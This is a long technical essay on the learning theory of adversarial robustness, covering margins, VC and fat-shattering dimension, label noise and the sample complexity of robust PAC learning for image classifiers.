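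One of Kienitz and colleagues' thirteen robust networks came from this work. It kept the training image's label at 93% of the blurred hull points, compared with 52% for the retrained version. Most of the robust networks were less confident than their retrained versions at these points, but this one was more confident, averaging 98%. A network with a larger margin can therefore confidently give the same label to images that show no clear object.

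*Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) adds the margin to the loss function. This loss can enlarge margins in the network's input, internal layers or output. On ImageNet, each training step took about 1.6 times as much computation as usual. The choice of layer matters for robustness because a large margin in an internal layer does not guarantee a large margin in pixel space, as Park and colleagues showed with their attack on learned features.

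### Robustness that arrives late

Standard training can also change the boundary long after accuracy has stopped improving. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun and colleagues (2024) trained networks well beyond that point, and many eventually became more robust to adversarial examples. They call this delayed robustness and relate it to grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

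Humayun and colleagues explain the gain in robustness through the linear pieces that make up a ReLU network's function. Each neuron switches on at a surface in the input space, and the function is linear between these surfaces. They track local complexity, which is higher at points with more surfaces nearby. Around the data, it first falls during training, then rises, then falls again. The networks become more robust during the second fall, when the surfaces move away from the data and gather near the decision boundary. The function therefore becomes simpler around most examples and more complex where the label changes, without adversarial training.

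*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) illustrates the same movement in a network trained on MNIST. This adds some support but does not test the effect on harder images. Longer training is not always enough either, since Vardi and colleagues' networks were still fragile when the loss was almost zero.

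## How can a boundary grow more complex when the VC dimension does not?

The last section compared training methods within one hypothesis class, but Sanyal and colleagues compare two classes. They construct a task on which every accurate straight line is fragile, while a class with a lower VC dimension contains a robust rule with a far more complex boundary. This is Theorem 2 in the preprint and Theorem 3 in the published version.

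### A staircase between two rows of discs

The inputs are points in the plane. Those within a distance r of one of the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on up to (k, k) have the label 0. The label is 1 for inputs in discs of the same radius around (2, 1), (3, 2) and so on up to (k + 1, k). Each example is a random point from a random disc. The proof works for r between about 0.3456 and 0.3536, and the figures below use the smallest of these values.

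The two rows of discs run diagonally side by side, and the line x₁ − x₂ = 0.5 separates them. Every centre is 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.3536 from this line, which leaves a margin of only 0.008 at the edge of each disc. If each row has at least two discs, no line gives a larger margin, because a separating line has to pass between the segment from (1, 1) to (2, 2) and the parallel segment from (2, 1) to (3, 2), which are 0.707 apart.

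The robust rule, called the parity rule, rounds both coordinates to the nearest whole number, adds them, and returns 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. The sum is 2i at the centre (i, i) and 2i + 1 at (i + 1, i), so the rule is right on every disc. Its output changes only where a coordinate passes a value halfway between two whole numbers. These points are at least 0.5 from every centre, which leaves a margin of 0.154 around each disc. The closest discs with different labels are 0.309 apart, so no classifier can guarantee a larger margin.

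| | Best line | Parity rule |
|---|---|---|
| Natural error | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest l2 margin | 0.008 | 0.154 |
| Adversarial error at l2 radius 0.02 | 0.4% | 0 |
| Adversarial error at l2 radius 0.145 | 14% | 0 |
| Straight pieces between the discs, for k pairs | 1 | 2k − 1 |

At radius 0.145, an attacker can push an input across the line if it lies in the outermost 0.137 of its disc on the side facing the line, a slice that contains 14% of the disc's area. The theorem guarantees only that the adversarial error exceeds 0.05%, which is much weaker than what the example shows. The proof is stated for any number of pairs, but a single pair is an exception, because the vertical line x₁ = 1.5 separates the discs around (1, 1) and (2, 1) with the same margin as the parity rule.

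The parity rule's full boundary is a checkerboard grid, but only a staircase of 2k − 1 segments, for k pairs, runs between discs with different labels. Ten pairs need 19 segments and a thousand pairs need 1,999. Robustness in this task requires that geometric complexity, because no robust boundary made of straight pieces can use fewer. To withstand attacks of size 0.145, the boundary has to pass between neighbouring discs through gaps only 0.019 wide, and a straight piece that went through two of these gaps would come too close to a disc.

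### Three against one

Lines in the plane have VC dimension 3. The robust class contains only two classifiers, the parity rule and its opposite. They can give a single point either label, but can give a pair of points only two of the four possible labellings, so the class has VC dimension 1.

Sanyal and colleagues say the robust class's VC dimension is lower by 1. That would be correct if the lines had to pass through the origin, because such lines have VC dimension 2. But no line through the origin separates even the discs around (1, 1) and (2, 1), so the class in the theorem has to include lines with an offset, which have VC dimension 3. The difference is therefore 2, which supports their claim slightly better than the figure they give.

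### Why a fixed representation cannot raise the VC dimension

The parity rule transforms the input by rounding it and then labels the result. A general lemma explains why the first step adds no capacity. Let φ be a fixed transformation and H a class of classifiers that act on transformed inputs. The class H∘φ contains every classifier of the form h(φ(x)), with h from H. Then

VC(H∘φ) ≤ VC(H)

*An Introduction to Permutation Processes (version 0.5)* (2024) lists this among the basic properties of VC dimension. To prove it, suppose H∘φ shatters the points x₁, …, xₙ. Then for every labelling, some h in H gives φ(x₁), …, φ(xₙ) the required labels. These transformed points must all be different, because some h must give any two of them different labels, which is impossible if they are the same point. So H shatters n distinct points, and n is at most VC(H).

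The transformation can fold the boundary any number of times. For example, the function 1 − |2x − 1| folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half, so that x and 1 − x land on the same value. Applying it 20 times sends 2²⁰ inputs, or about a million, to each value strictly between 0 and 1. A classifier that returns red when the folded value exceeds a threshold t strictly between 0 and 1 therefore has about a million boundary points on the original interval, but the class of these classifiers still has VC dimension 1. A learner can choose only t, which moves all the boundary points together.

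A fairer comparison for the discs replaces the two parity rules with the class that rounds both coordinates and then applies any straight line. By the lemma, the VC dimension of this class is at most 3. It is exactly 3, because rounding leaves (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged and lines shatter those points. The line x₁ − x₂ = 0.5, applied after rounding, produces the same staircase between the discs as the parity rule.

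Both classes now have VC dimension 3, and in both the learner must fit a line to the data. Every separating line is fragile without rounding, but once the inputs are rounded, any line that labels all the rounded centres correctly has a margin of 0.154 on the discs. Nakkiran's rounding classifier becomes robust in the same way, by removing small changes before a linear rule adds up the evidence.

The lemma requires the transformation to stay fixed. Rules that return red where sin(ωx + θ) is positive have infinite VC dimension if the learner can choose the frequency ω. If ω is fixed and the learner chooses only the shift θ, the VC dimension is 2, no matter how high the frequency is or how many boundary points it creates.

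A neural network usually learns its representation along with its final decision, so the lemma applies to the last layer only if the earlier layers are fixed in advance. *Boosting Simple Learners* (2020) gives a bound for the case in which a learner also chooses the inner functions. If it picks T two-valued classifiers from classes B₁, …, B_T and combines their outputs with a rule from a class G, the VC dimension is at most

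c_T · ( VC(B₁) + … + VC(B_T) + VC(G) )

where c_T grows in proportion to log T. With 100 freely chosen lines in the plane, the lines alone contribute 300 to the sum. The same staircase can thus cost a learner almost nothing or a great deal, depending on how much of it the learner has to find.

### A class chosen with the answer known

The main objection to the theorem is that VC dimension is a property of a class of classifiers, and Sanyal and colleagues chose their robust class for a task they had designed. Any single classifier forms a class of VC dimension 0. If a robust classifier for photographs exists, that classifier and its opposite form a class of VC dimension 1 for a two-class task, and one correctly labelled photograph is enough to choose between them. But building this class requires already having the robust classifier.

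Several natural classes contain the staircase between ten pairs of discs:

| Class | VC dimension |
|---|---|
| The parity rule alone | 0 |
| The parity rule and its opposite | 1 |
| Round both coordinates, then apply any line | 3 |
| 1-nearest-neighbour classifiers with 20 stored points | at least 20 |
| 1-nearest-neighbour classifiers with any number of stored points | infinite |

Moving the data shows how much the parity class depends on prior knowledge. If every disc moves by half a unit along both axes, the parity rule's grid lines cross at each disc's centre and divide it into four quarters with alternating labels. Both the parity rule and its opposite are then wrong on half the inputs. A straight line can move with the discs and still separate them.

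The theorem provides a counterexample to the claim that an intricate boundary implies a high VC dimension. However, it does not show that a learner that must discover the right representation can become robust without needing more data.

Learning the representation can raise the VC dimension by an amount that depends on the number of candidates. According to *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (2024), composing a class H with a finite set of N transformations gives a VC dimension of order VC(H) + log N. Suppose a learner can choose among 1,000 grids that differ in spacing and position, and then apply any line to the rounded input. For each grid, the class has VC dimension at most 3, so by the Sauer–Shelah lemma it can label 21 points in at most 1 + 21 + 210 + 1,330 = 1,562 ways. A thousand grids therefore allow at most 1.56 million labellings,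 fewer than the 2.10 million possible, so the VC dimension is at most 20. With a million grids, the same calculation gives a VC dimension of at most 32.

These increases are modest, since the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension. In the worst case, a thousand grids would require about seven times as many examples as one grid. But if the learner can choose any spacing for the parity rule, the VC dimension becomes infinite, because the rule's answer alternates along a single axis like the sine rule's, and choosing the spacing sets the frequency.

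The objection also matters for the blob experiment, in which Sanyal and colleagues compared networks with a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier. That classifier can reproduce any labelling of any finite set of distinct points by storing the points with their labels, so its class has infinite VC dimension. *Bounding the Fat Shattering Dimension of a Composition Function Class* (2011) gives another example of infinite VC dimension, the class of all subsets of an infinite set. The experiment suggests that a more intricate boundary leaves more room around the blobs, and the theorem shows that an intricate boundary can come from a class with a low VC dimension, but neither establishes both for the same data.

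A method can also be useful even if its VC dimension is infinite. *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* shows that support vector machines, a standard method for finding large margins, can have very large or even infinite VC dimension. A guarantee for such a method has to come from something other than the VC dimension of the set of classifiers it could return.

### When the more flexible class is the fragile one

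Sanyal and colleagues prove another theorem in which some training labels are wrong. This time the robust classifier comes from a class with a moderate VC dimension, and the fragile one from a class with an infinite VC dimension.

The inputs are numbers between 0 and 2ⁿ, each within 1/4 of a whole number from a small set. The true label depends on a hidden selection of that whole number's n binary digits. It is 1 if an odd number of the selected digits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the selected digits are the first and third from the right. Then 5, or 101 in binary, has the label 0 because both selected digits are 1, while 6, or 110, has the label 1 because only one of them is. Each training label is then flipped with probability η < 1/2.

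The robust class contains one parity rule for every possible list of digits, 2ⁿ rules in total. Its VC dimension is n because the rules shatter the numbers 1, 2, 4, …, 2ⁿ⁻¹, each of which has a single binary digit equal to 1, and shattering n + 1 points would take 2ⁿ⁺¹ rules. All these rules round their input, so none can give different labels to two examples near the same whole number. With enough data, most labels near each whole number are correct, and the best-fitting rule follows that majority. It doesn't fit the wrong labels, so its training error is about η, but its natural error is zero, and so is its adversarial error at any radius below 1/4.

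The other class contains unions of intervals, classifiers that return 1 inside any interval on a list and 0 elsewhere. Unions of k intervals have VC dimension 2k, so without a limit on k the VC dimension is infinite. Such a classifier can fit a wrong label by changing its answer only at the mislabeled point. New examples almost never land on that point, so the natural error can still be zero.

But every new example within the attack radius of a mislabelled point is then open to attack. Sanyal and colleagues prove that, for any radius above zero, enough training data will raise the adversarial error to at least 10%. Suppose the inputs lie near 20 whole numbers, 10% of labels are wrong and the attack radius is 0.05. With 1,000 training examples, about 60% of new inputs have a mislabelled example within that radius.

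Counting boundary points over the whole range would again be misleading. The parity rule is more robust than the union of intervals and comes from a class with lower VC dimension, but it can have far more boundary points. If n is 20 and the hidden list contains only the last digit, the parity rule's output changes about a million times between 0 and 2²⁰. A union of intervals that fits all 1,000 examples, including about 100 wrong labels, needs fewer than 250 boundary points.

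The larger class also contains a classifier as robust as the parity rule, a union of intervals that follows the majority label near each whole number and ignores the wrong labels. The larger class makes it possible to fit the wrong labels, but the fragility comes from requiring zero training error.

Shifting a union of intervals gives another union of intervals, whereas the parity rules are tied to fixed positions. Based on this difference, Sanyal and colleagues suggest that building too many invariances into neural networks might reduce robustness. The theorem supports this only weakly because the two classes also differ greatly in capacity.

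### How wrong labels create adversarial examples

In benign overfitting, a model fits every wrong label in its training data and still classifies new examples well. Sanyal and colleagues question whether this is benign, because it can make a classifier vulnerable to adversarial examples without making it inaccurate. Their Theorem 1 gives conditions under which this happens to any classifier with zero training error, whatever its hypothesis class.

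Suppose N small balls of radius ρ together hold a share c₁ of the data, and each ball contains inputs of only one class. If a ball contains even one mislabelled training example that the classifier has fitted, every input in the ball is within 2ρ of a point that the classifier gets wrong. If every ball contains such an example, the adversarial error at radius 2ρ is at least c₁.

The number of examples needed follows from a short calculation. Let each ball have probability at least c₂/N, and let each label be wrong with probability η. A training example then lands in a given ball with a wrong label with probability at least ηc₂/N. All m examples miss this outcome with probability at most e^(−ηc₂m/N). Adding up the failure probabilities for all N balls shows that

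m ≥ (N/(ηc₂)) · ln(N/δ)

examples are enough with probability at least 1 − δ. If 100 equally likely balls hold all the data and 1% of labels are wrong, about 76,000 examples give a 95% chance that every possible input is open to attack. Only about 760 of those examples are mislabelled. A classifier that is correct everywhere else has no natural error at all.

Sanyal and colleagues tested this idea on 4,000 training examples, which they made by adding random noise to two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1, and flipping some of the labels. With little pixel noise, the network could not fit the wrong labels, and both its test error and adversarial error stayed low. With moderate pixel noise, it began to fit them, and its adversarial error rose rapidly while its test error remained very low. In the network's internal representation, most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples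 of the opposite class.

Adversarial error again rose much faster than test error as the share of random labels increased, both on the full MNIST dataset and with three network architectures on CIFAR-10. The small experiment also suggested why stopping training early can help. After 20 training steps, the network separated the correctly labelled examples but had not yet fitted the wrong labels, and far fewer attacks succeeded than after 160 steps.

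Adversarial training avoids some of this damage by leaving some wrong labels unfitted, about 12% of them in the MNIST experiment in the last section. Adversarially trained networks also misclassify some unusual images with correct labels. Sanyal and colleagues measure how unusual an image is by its self-influence, which is how much less likely a model is to classify the image correctly when that image is left out of training. Images that only the adversarially trained network got wrong had higher self-influence than average. Test sets contain similar images, so failing to fit the unusual training images also lowers natural accuracy somewhat.

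Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, describe the assumptions of Theorem 1 as extremely strong. It is unclear why real data would contain suitable balls, especially balls with only one class in each. They replace these assumptions with a covering number N, the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover a chosen region. If the region has probability p and labels are wrong with probability η, then

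m ≥ (8N/(pη)) · ln(2N/δ)

examples guarantee an adversarial error of at least p/4 at radius ρ, with probability at least 1 − δ, for any classifier that fits them all. The factor 1/4 arises because the proof uses only the more common class, which accounts for at least half the region, and then only the denser balls, which cover at least half of that class.

The number of balls can be enormous. For MNIST images and an l-infinity radius of 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem needs at least 10⁷⁸⁴ examples. Their estimate seems too high, because 5⁷⁸⁴ (about 10⁵⁴⁸) balls of radius 0.1 cover the full pixel space. No dataset could contain either number of examples, but the experiments found strong effects with about 50,000 images.

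Paleka and Sanyal also proved that the large number of examples is sometimes unavoidable. For data spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, a classifier can fit 1.01^d noisy examples while its adversarial error goes to zero as d grows. In 3,072 dimensions, this is about 19 trillion examples. The classifier is correct everywhere except at the mislabelled points, which are so far apart that few new inputs come near them.

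Wrong labels alone therefore cannot explain why networks become fragile with so little data. The explanation must also involve the structure of the data or the way networks fit wrong labels. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate the second possibility with data on a line in the plane. Their classifier gives the wrong label to a T-shaped region around each mislabelled point. The stem touches the line only at that point, but the wide top lies just above the line, where an attacker can reach it from many correctly classified inputs. They conjecture that two-layer networks have a similar tendency. If so, a realistic number of examples would be enough to make these networks fragile.

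The kind of labelling error also affects robustness. One experiment compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 labels from human annotators, about 9% of which were wrong, with networks trained on labels with the same share of random errors. The network that fitted the human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels, while random errors reduced robustness more. People tended to mislabel unusual images, which have fewer similar images nearby for an attacker to exploit. Theorem 1 assumes random errors, so it probably overstates the harm from ordinary labelling mistakes.

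### Measuring capacity at a margin

VC dimension depends on which labellings a class can produce, regardless of how far its boundaries are from the data. Win-Vector's *How sure are you that large margin implies low VC dimension?* notes that few readers are likely to have seen a rigorous proof of the claim in its title, and that margins are hard to express in the standard definition. The fat-shattering dimension addresses this difficulty by including a margin in its definition.

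It applies to functions that return a number, such as f(x) in the first example of a line. A class shatters the points x₁, …, xₙ at scale γ if there are fixed levels s₁, …, sₙ such that, for every labelling, some function f in the class satisfies

f(xᵢ) ≥ sᵢ + γ if xᵢ is red, and f(xᵢ) ≤ sᵢ − γ if xᵢ is blue

The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is the size of the largest set the class can shatter in this way. Increasing γ makes the condition harder to meet, so the dimension can only fall or stay the same.

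This measure can be finite even for nearest-neighbour classifiers, whose VC dimension is infinite. Let f(x) be the distance from x to a classifier's boundary, made negative on the blue side. f changes by at most 1 for each unit of distance, however intricate the boundary. For the class of all functions with this property, the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is the largest number of points that fit into the input space at least 2γ apart. If two points are closer than that, they cannot have different labels and both have a margin of γ. Points at least 2γ apart can have any labels, because a nearest-neighbour classifier gives each of them a margin of at least γ.

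In a unit square under the l-infinity norm, 36 points can have arbitrary labels at γ = 0.1, and 9 can at γ = 0.2. On the discs, the best line has an l-infinity margin of about 0.0057, and the parity rule has one of 0.154. In the unit square, 7,921 points can have arbitrary labels at the line's margin, but only 16 can at the parity rule's. These counts allow boundaries of any shape, so requiring a large margin reduces capacity far more than requiring a small one, even though the large margin requires a staircase boundary.

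This is a better answer to the hindsight objection than the parity class, because a learner can look for a large margin without knowing the grid. But it gives little reassurance for images, because the number of well-separated points grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. At the nearest-neighbour classifier's guaranteed CIFAR-10 margin of 0.106, five well-separated values fit along each pixel coordinate, so the fat-shattering dimension over the whole pixel space is 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷. With a capacity that large, fitting 50,000 training images gives no guarantee of accuracy on new ones, and the l-infinity nearest-neighbour classifier misclassifies most CIFAR-10 test images.

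## Does a finite VC dimension make robust learning possible?

With enough data, a learner can reach a low natural error on any class with a finite VC dimension. In robust learning, the goal is a low adversarial error. The simplest version assumes that some classifier in the class has zero adversarial error at a known radius γ. The learner must, with high probability, return a classifier whose adversarial error at that radius is at most ε. The number of examples may depend on the class and on ε, but not on the distribution.

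A finite VC dimension makes robust learning possible, but sometimes only if the learner may return a classifier outside the hypothesis class. Such a learner is called improper, and one that must return a member of the class is called proper. Proper learning is enough for natural error whenever the VC dimension is finite. However, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, constructed a class of VC dimension 1 on which every proper learner fails for adversarial error. They also found an improper learner that succeeds on every class with a finite VC dimension.

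### More patterns of mistakes than of labels

The ordinary VC guarantee depends on how many different patterns of mistakes the classifiers can make on a sample. Without perturbations, this number equals the number of ways they can label the sample, but it can be larger when an attacker perturbs the inputs.

For each classifier, the robust loss class contains a function that equals 1 on the examples the classifier gets wrong under attack and 0 on all others. If this class has a finite VC dimension, a learner can learn robustly by choosing the classifier with the lowest adversarial error on the training examples, and the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to that dimension. Adversarial training is meant to approximate this classifier.

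The robust loss class can have a far higher VC dimension than the class of classifiers. *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) gives an example in which the inputs are points with whole-number coordinates, and each classifier labels a single point red and all others blue. The class of classifiers has VC dimension 1, because no classifier labels two points red.

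An attacker who can change every coordinate by up to 1 can fool a classifier with its red point at (0, 0) on both of the blue examples (−1, 1) and (1, −1). With the red point at (1, 0), the attack works only on the second example, with (0, 1) only on the first, and with (1, 1) on neither. All four patterns of mistakes occur, so the robust loss class shatters the two examples. The same construction works with n examples in n dimensions. With 3,072 coordinates, the classifiers still have VC dimension 1, but the robust loss class has VC dimension at least 3,072.

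### A robust classifier that no proper learner can find

When the robust loss class is large, one method of proof fails, but another proper learner might still succeed. Montasser and colleagues ruled this out by constructing a class in which every classifier is vulnerable to attack at some points, and a training sample doesn't reveal all of them.

In this example, 300 inputs all have the true label red and are far enough apart that the balls around them do not overlap. For every choice of 100 of these inputs, the class contains one classifier. It returns blue at one point in the ball around each chosen input, but never at the input itself, and red everywhere else. These 100 blue points are the classifier's flaws, and no two classifiers share a flaw. The class has VC dimension 1. Two flaws of the same classifier always get the same label, and two flaws of different classifiers are never both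 blue, so no pair of points gets all four labellings.

Suppose the data come from 200 of the 300 inputs, each equally likely. Only the classifier whose flaws all lie near the other 100 inputs has zero adversarial error, and a proper learner must find it from 100 examples. At least 100 of the 200 inputs are missing from those examples, and nothing in the examples distinguishes them from the 100 inputs that never occur. The learner can choose a classifier with no flaws near the training examples, but on average at least half of the flaws then lie near inputs that do occur. The average adversarial error is therefore at least 25%, although the natural error is zero.

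The argument works for any number of examples m, with 3m inputs and m flaws. Montasser and colleagues combined the constructions for every m into a single class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, however many examples it gets.

An improper learner could solve the 300-input task by returning a classifier that outputs red everywhere. It could also take a majority vote among any three members of the class. No two members share a flaw, so at most one of the three is wrong at any point, and the vote is right everywhere.

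This class is artificial, because its members misclassify isolated points that no ordinary test would include. Montasser and colleagues left open whether any practical class, such as the networks with a given architecture, has the same gap between proper and improper learning.

### The improper learner

The learner that succeeds on every class with a finite VC dimension also predicts by a vote among classifiers. It first builds a large pool by robustly fitting a classifier from the class to every subset of the training data of a certain size, proportional to the VC dimension. It then replaces each training example with all its permitted perturbations. There may be infinitely many of these, so it keeps only one from each group that exactly the same classifiers in the pool misclassify.

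The learner then uses boosting, a method that combines weak classifiers into a strong one. In each round, it weights the remaining perturbations and picks a classifier from the pool whose weighted error is below one third. Such a classifier always exists. The learner then raises the weights of the perturbations this classifier got wrong, so they count more in the next round. After enough rounds, at least five ninths of the chosen classifiers are right on each perturbation. A random selection of these classifiers is enough to keep the majority right on every perturbation.

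The final vote is robust on the training examples. It is also robust on new ones, because a small part of the training data determines it completely. If k of the m examples are enough to reconstruct the vote, its adversarial error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

(k·ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (m − k)

With k = 100, m = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 1.2%.

k depends on the dual VC dimension d*, which reverses the roles of classifiers and inputs. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers whose outputs can form every possible pattern as the input varies. The vote needs a number of classifiers proportional to d*, and each classifier depends on a number of examples proportional to d, so k is proportional to d·d*. For flat boundaries, d* is proportional to d. In general, it can be as high as 2^(d+1) − 1, which makes the sample bound exponential in the VC dimension. For d = 10, d·d* can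 reach 20,470. The computation is even more demanding, because the number of robust fits grows like m^d, which is on the order of a billion for d = 3 and m = 1,000 examples.

This means that a low VC dimension of the target class does not limit the complexity of the robust predictor. A vote among many lines has a boundary with many pieces, and the class of all such votes has a much higher VC dimension than the class of lines. The learner can still return such a vote, and the number of examples it needs depends only on the target class. A predictor outside the class can also have a simpler boundary than those in it. In the 300-input task, the robust vote has no boundary, while each member of the class has 100 isolated flaws.

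The guarantee also requires the target class to contain a robust classifier. No line is robust on the two rows of discs in the last section, so the theorem does not guarantee that a vote among lines would be robust.

### When proper learning is enough

Cullina and colleagues call the VC dimension of the robust loss class the adversarial VC dimension. If it is a finite number D, then with probability at least 1 − δ, robust fitting comes within ε of the lowest adversarial error in the hypothesis class after at most a constant times (D·log(D/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε² examples.

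They proved that flat boundaries in n dimensions have an adversarial VC dimension of n + 1, the same as their ordinary VC dimension. The proof requires the set of permitted perturbations to be closed, convex and symmetric about the origin. Every l_p ball with p ≥ 1 meets these conditions, including the l2 and l-infinity balls. An attack that replaces a few pixels with arbitrary values violates convexity, because the average of two such changes can alter more pixels than the attack permits.

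For classifiers with flat boundaries, the adversarial VC dimension is at most n + 1, where n is the number of weights. Such a classifier is wrong under attack exactly when an example's margin is too small, counting the margin as negative on the wrong side. After a suitable scaling, this margin is a linear function of the n weights and the offset. With only these n + 1 adjustable numbers, the classifiers cannot produce every pattern of mistakes on more than n + 1 examples. If the attacker can also change some coordinates without limit, the adversarial VC dimension falls by one for each of them, because only classifiers that ignore those coordinates can be right under attack.

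The result describes how quickly a learner finds a good flat boundary, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. On the discs, for example, no line is robust, so a learner can't find one with any amount of data.

Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour showed that proper learning also works if each input has a finite number k of permitted perturbations. The number of examples needed then grows roughly as d·log k, and Montasser and colleagues point out that proper learners sometimes cannot avoid the factor log k. Digital images have finitely many permitted perturbations. At l-infinity radius 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, so log k is about 8,700. The impossibility result therefore does not strictly apply to digital images, but a proper learner could still need thousands of times as many examples as an ordinary learner.

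A finite VC dimension is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary. Suppose the class contains every possible classifier, so its VC dimension is infinite, and the attacker can turn any input into any other. Only a classifier that always returns the same label can then be robust, and one training example is enough to choose the label.

### Which property decides?

One variant of the VC dimension counts how many whole balls, instead of points, a class can shatter. For flat boundaries and the l2 norm, this is the fat-shattering dimension from the last section. Montasser and colleagues showed in 2019 that a finite value is necessary for robust learning but not sufficient, since robust learning can fail even when the value is zero.

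Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, found a dimension that does characterise which classes are robustly learnable. They derived it from a generalisation of the one-inclusion graph. In the classical graph, each node is a labelling that the class can give to a set of points, and an edge joins two labellings that differ at one point. Directing an edge means choosing a prediction for that point. From the generalised graph, they built a learner that is close to the best possible for each combination of class and permitted perturbations. They also proved that their 2019 learner can be far from the best. But they only conjectured how the new dimension relates to the VC dimension, so the exponential bound remained.

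Tolerant robust learning is an easier goal. The attacker can move an input by up to γ, but the learner only has to do as well as the best classifier in the class does against an attacker with a slightly larger radius, such as 1.1γ. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* proves that a number of examples roughly proportional to the VC dimension is then enough for any class. The bound also multiplies the VC dimension by a factor proportional to the number of input coordinates, which is about 7,400 for 3,072 coordinates and a 10% larger radius. The paper's learner is "almost proper", since it returns a classifier similar to a member of the class. Fully proper learning remains impossible for some classes of VC dimension 1, even with tolerance.

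### From exponential to linear

Two papers in 2026 removed the exponential bound without relying on tolerance. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved that the number of examples needed is at most proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε, whatever the permitted perturbations. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* independently proved the same bound. It also gives the best possible rate when no classifier in the class is perfectly robust, a case where Montasser's bound has an extra logarithmic factor.

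Both use bagging, which trains classifiers on many random parts of the training data and takes a majority vote. A single classifier that fits its training data robustly may still be fragile near many new examples, as in the 300-input task. But classifiers trained on different parts of the data tend to be fragile at different points, so most of them are right at any one point.

The second paper has a short proof of this. Its learner fits a robust classifier to every subset of the training data and takes a majority vote. Suppose the vote over the subsets without example i is wrong at some permitted perturbation zᵢ of that example. Then at least half of those subsets produce a classifier that is wrong at zᵢ. Classifiers fitted to subsets that include i are right on every permitted perturbation of i, so any classifier that is wrong at zᵢ must come from a subset without i.

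Let q be the number of examples for which this happens. At most a fraction 1/2^r of the subsets can produce a given pattern of r mistakes at the points zᵢ, because each such subset must have left out the same r examples. A class of VC dimension d can produce only about (eq/d)^d patterns on q points, where e ≈ 2.718. If q were large, these patterns would be too few to account for all the mistakes, and the count gives q ≤ 60d, however many training examples there are. The ordinary VC dimension is enough because the proof considers one perturbation of each example instead of the whole ball.

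For lines in the plane, d is 3, so at most 180 examples can fail in this way. With 18,000 examples, the average adversarial error is then at most 1%, provided some line is perfectly robust.

Voting over every subset would take 2^m robust fits, but a random sample of subsets is enough if its size is proportional to d*. Montasser proved that some classes require this many. For every d, there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner that computes fewer than d* robust fits has an adversarial error above 20% with probability at least one third, however many training examples it has. For d = 10, the learner needs at least 2,047 robust fits, whereas three ordinary fits are enough when there is no attacker. The theorem assumes that the learner can get information about the class only through robust fits. Under that assumption, robustness in the worst case requires exponentially more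 computation, but not exponentially more data.

These results do not yet give a method for training robust networks. The proof requires every classifier in the vote to be exactly robust on its own training examples, which adversarial training does not ensure. The second paper suggests combining adversarially trained networks by bagging, but leaves this for future work.

### Why an easy task can still need more data

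In the worst case, then, robustness increases the number of examples needed by at most a constant factor. But on a particular task, it can increase the number a lot. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a very simple task in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. The two classes are round Gaussian clouds in n dimensions, centred at θ and −θ. The length of θ is √n, so a typical coordinate of the centre is about 1 or −1. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of up to a constant times n^(1/4).

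One example is enough for a natural error of at most 1%. The learner multiplies each example by its label, +1 or −1, and uses the average of these products as the weights of a linear classifier. The table gives approximate errors for n = 10,000, centres with coordinates of exactly ±1, and noise with standard deviation 5.

| Training examples | Natural error | Adversarial error at l-infinity radius 0.25 |
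|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006% | 53% |
| 2 | under 0.001% | 8% |
| 4 | under 0.001% | 0.04% |

When the weights are learned from one example, most of each weight is noise. The contributions of this noise largely cancel across the 10,000 coordinates of an unperturbed input, but an attacker can choose the sign of every change so that they add up. Averaging m examples divides the noise in the weights by √m.

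Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for l-infinity radii γ between ¼n^(−1/4) and ¼, a number of examples proportional to γ²√n is enough for an adversarial error of at most 1%. They also proved that, when the noise is proportional to n^(1/4) and the centre is random, any learning algorithm given fewer than about γ²√n/log n examples has an expected adversarial error close to one half, whatever type of classifier it produces. At a fixed radius, the gap in sample size between ordinary and robust learning therefore grows almost as fast as √n.

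This is compatible with the 2026 theorems, which compare standard and robust learning on the hardest distribution for each. Flat boundaries in 10,000 dimensions have VC dimension 10,001, so the worst case takes thousands of examples with or without an attacker. The Gaussian task takes far fewer examples in both cases, though more with an attacker than without.

The gap can also depend on the type of classifier. In a second task, every coordinate is 1 or −1 and gives weak evidence of the label, as in Nakkiran's Construction 1. One example is again enough for a low natural error. Linear classifiers need on the order of γ²n/log n examples for a low adversarial error, at radii up to about n^(−1/4). But if the classifier first rounds each coordinate, as Nakkiran's does, one example is enough for any radius below 1.

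Experiments with images are consistent with this. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 until it fitted the training images even under attack. Its accuracy on test images was about 87% without an attack and 47% with one. On MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white, accuracy under attack was around 90%, and the gap between training and test images was small. Adding a rounding step to the MNIST network greatly reduced the number of images it needed. On SVHN, accuracy without an attack stopped improving at a much smaller training set size than accuracy under attack. These results suggest that image classifiers are fragile partly because they have too little training data, although a different training method might use the same images better.

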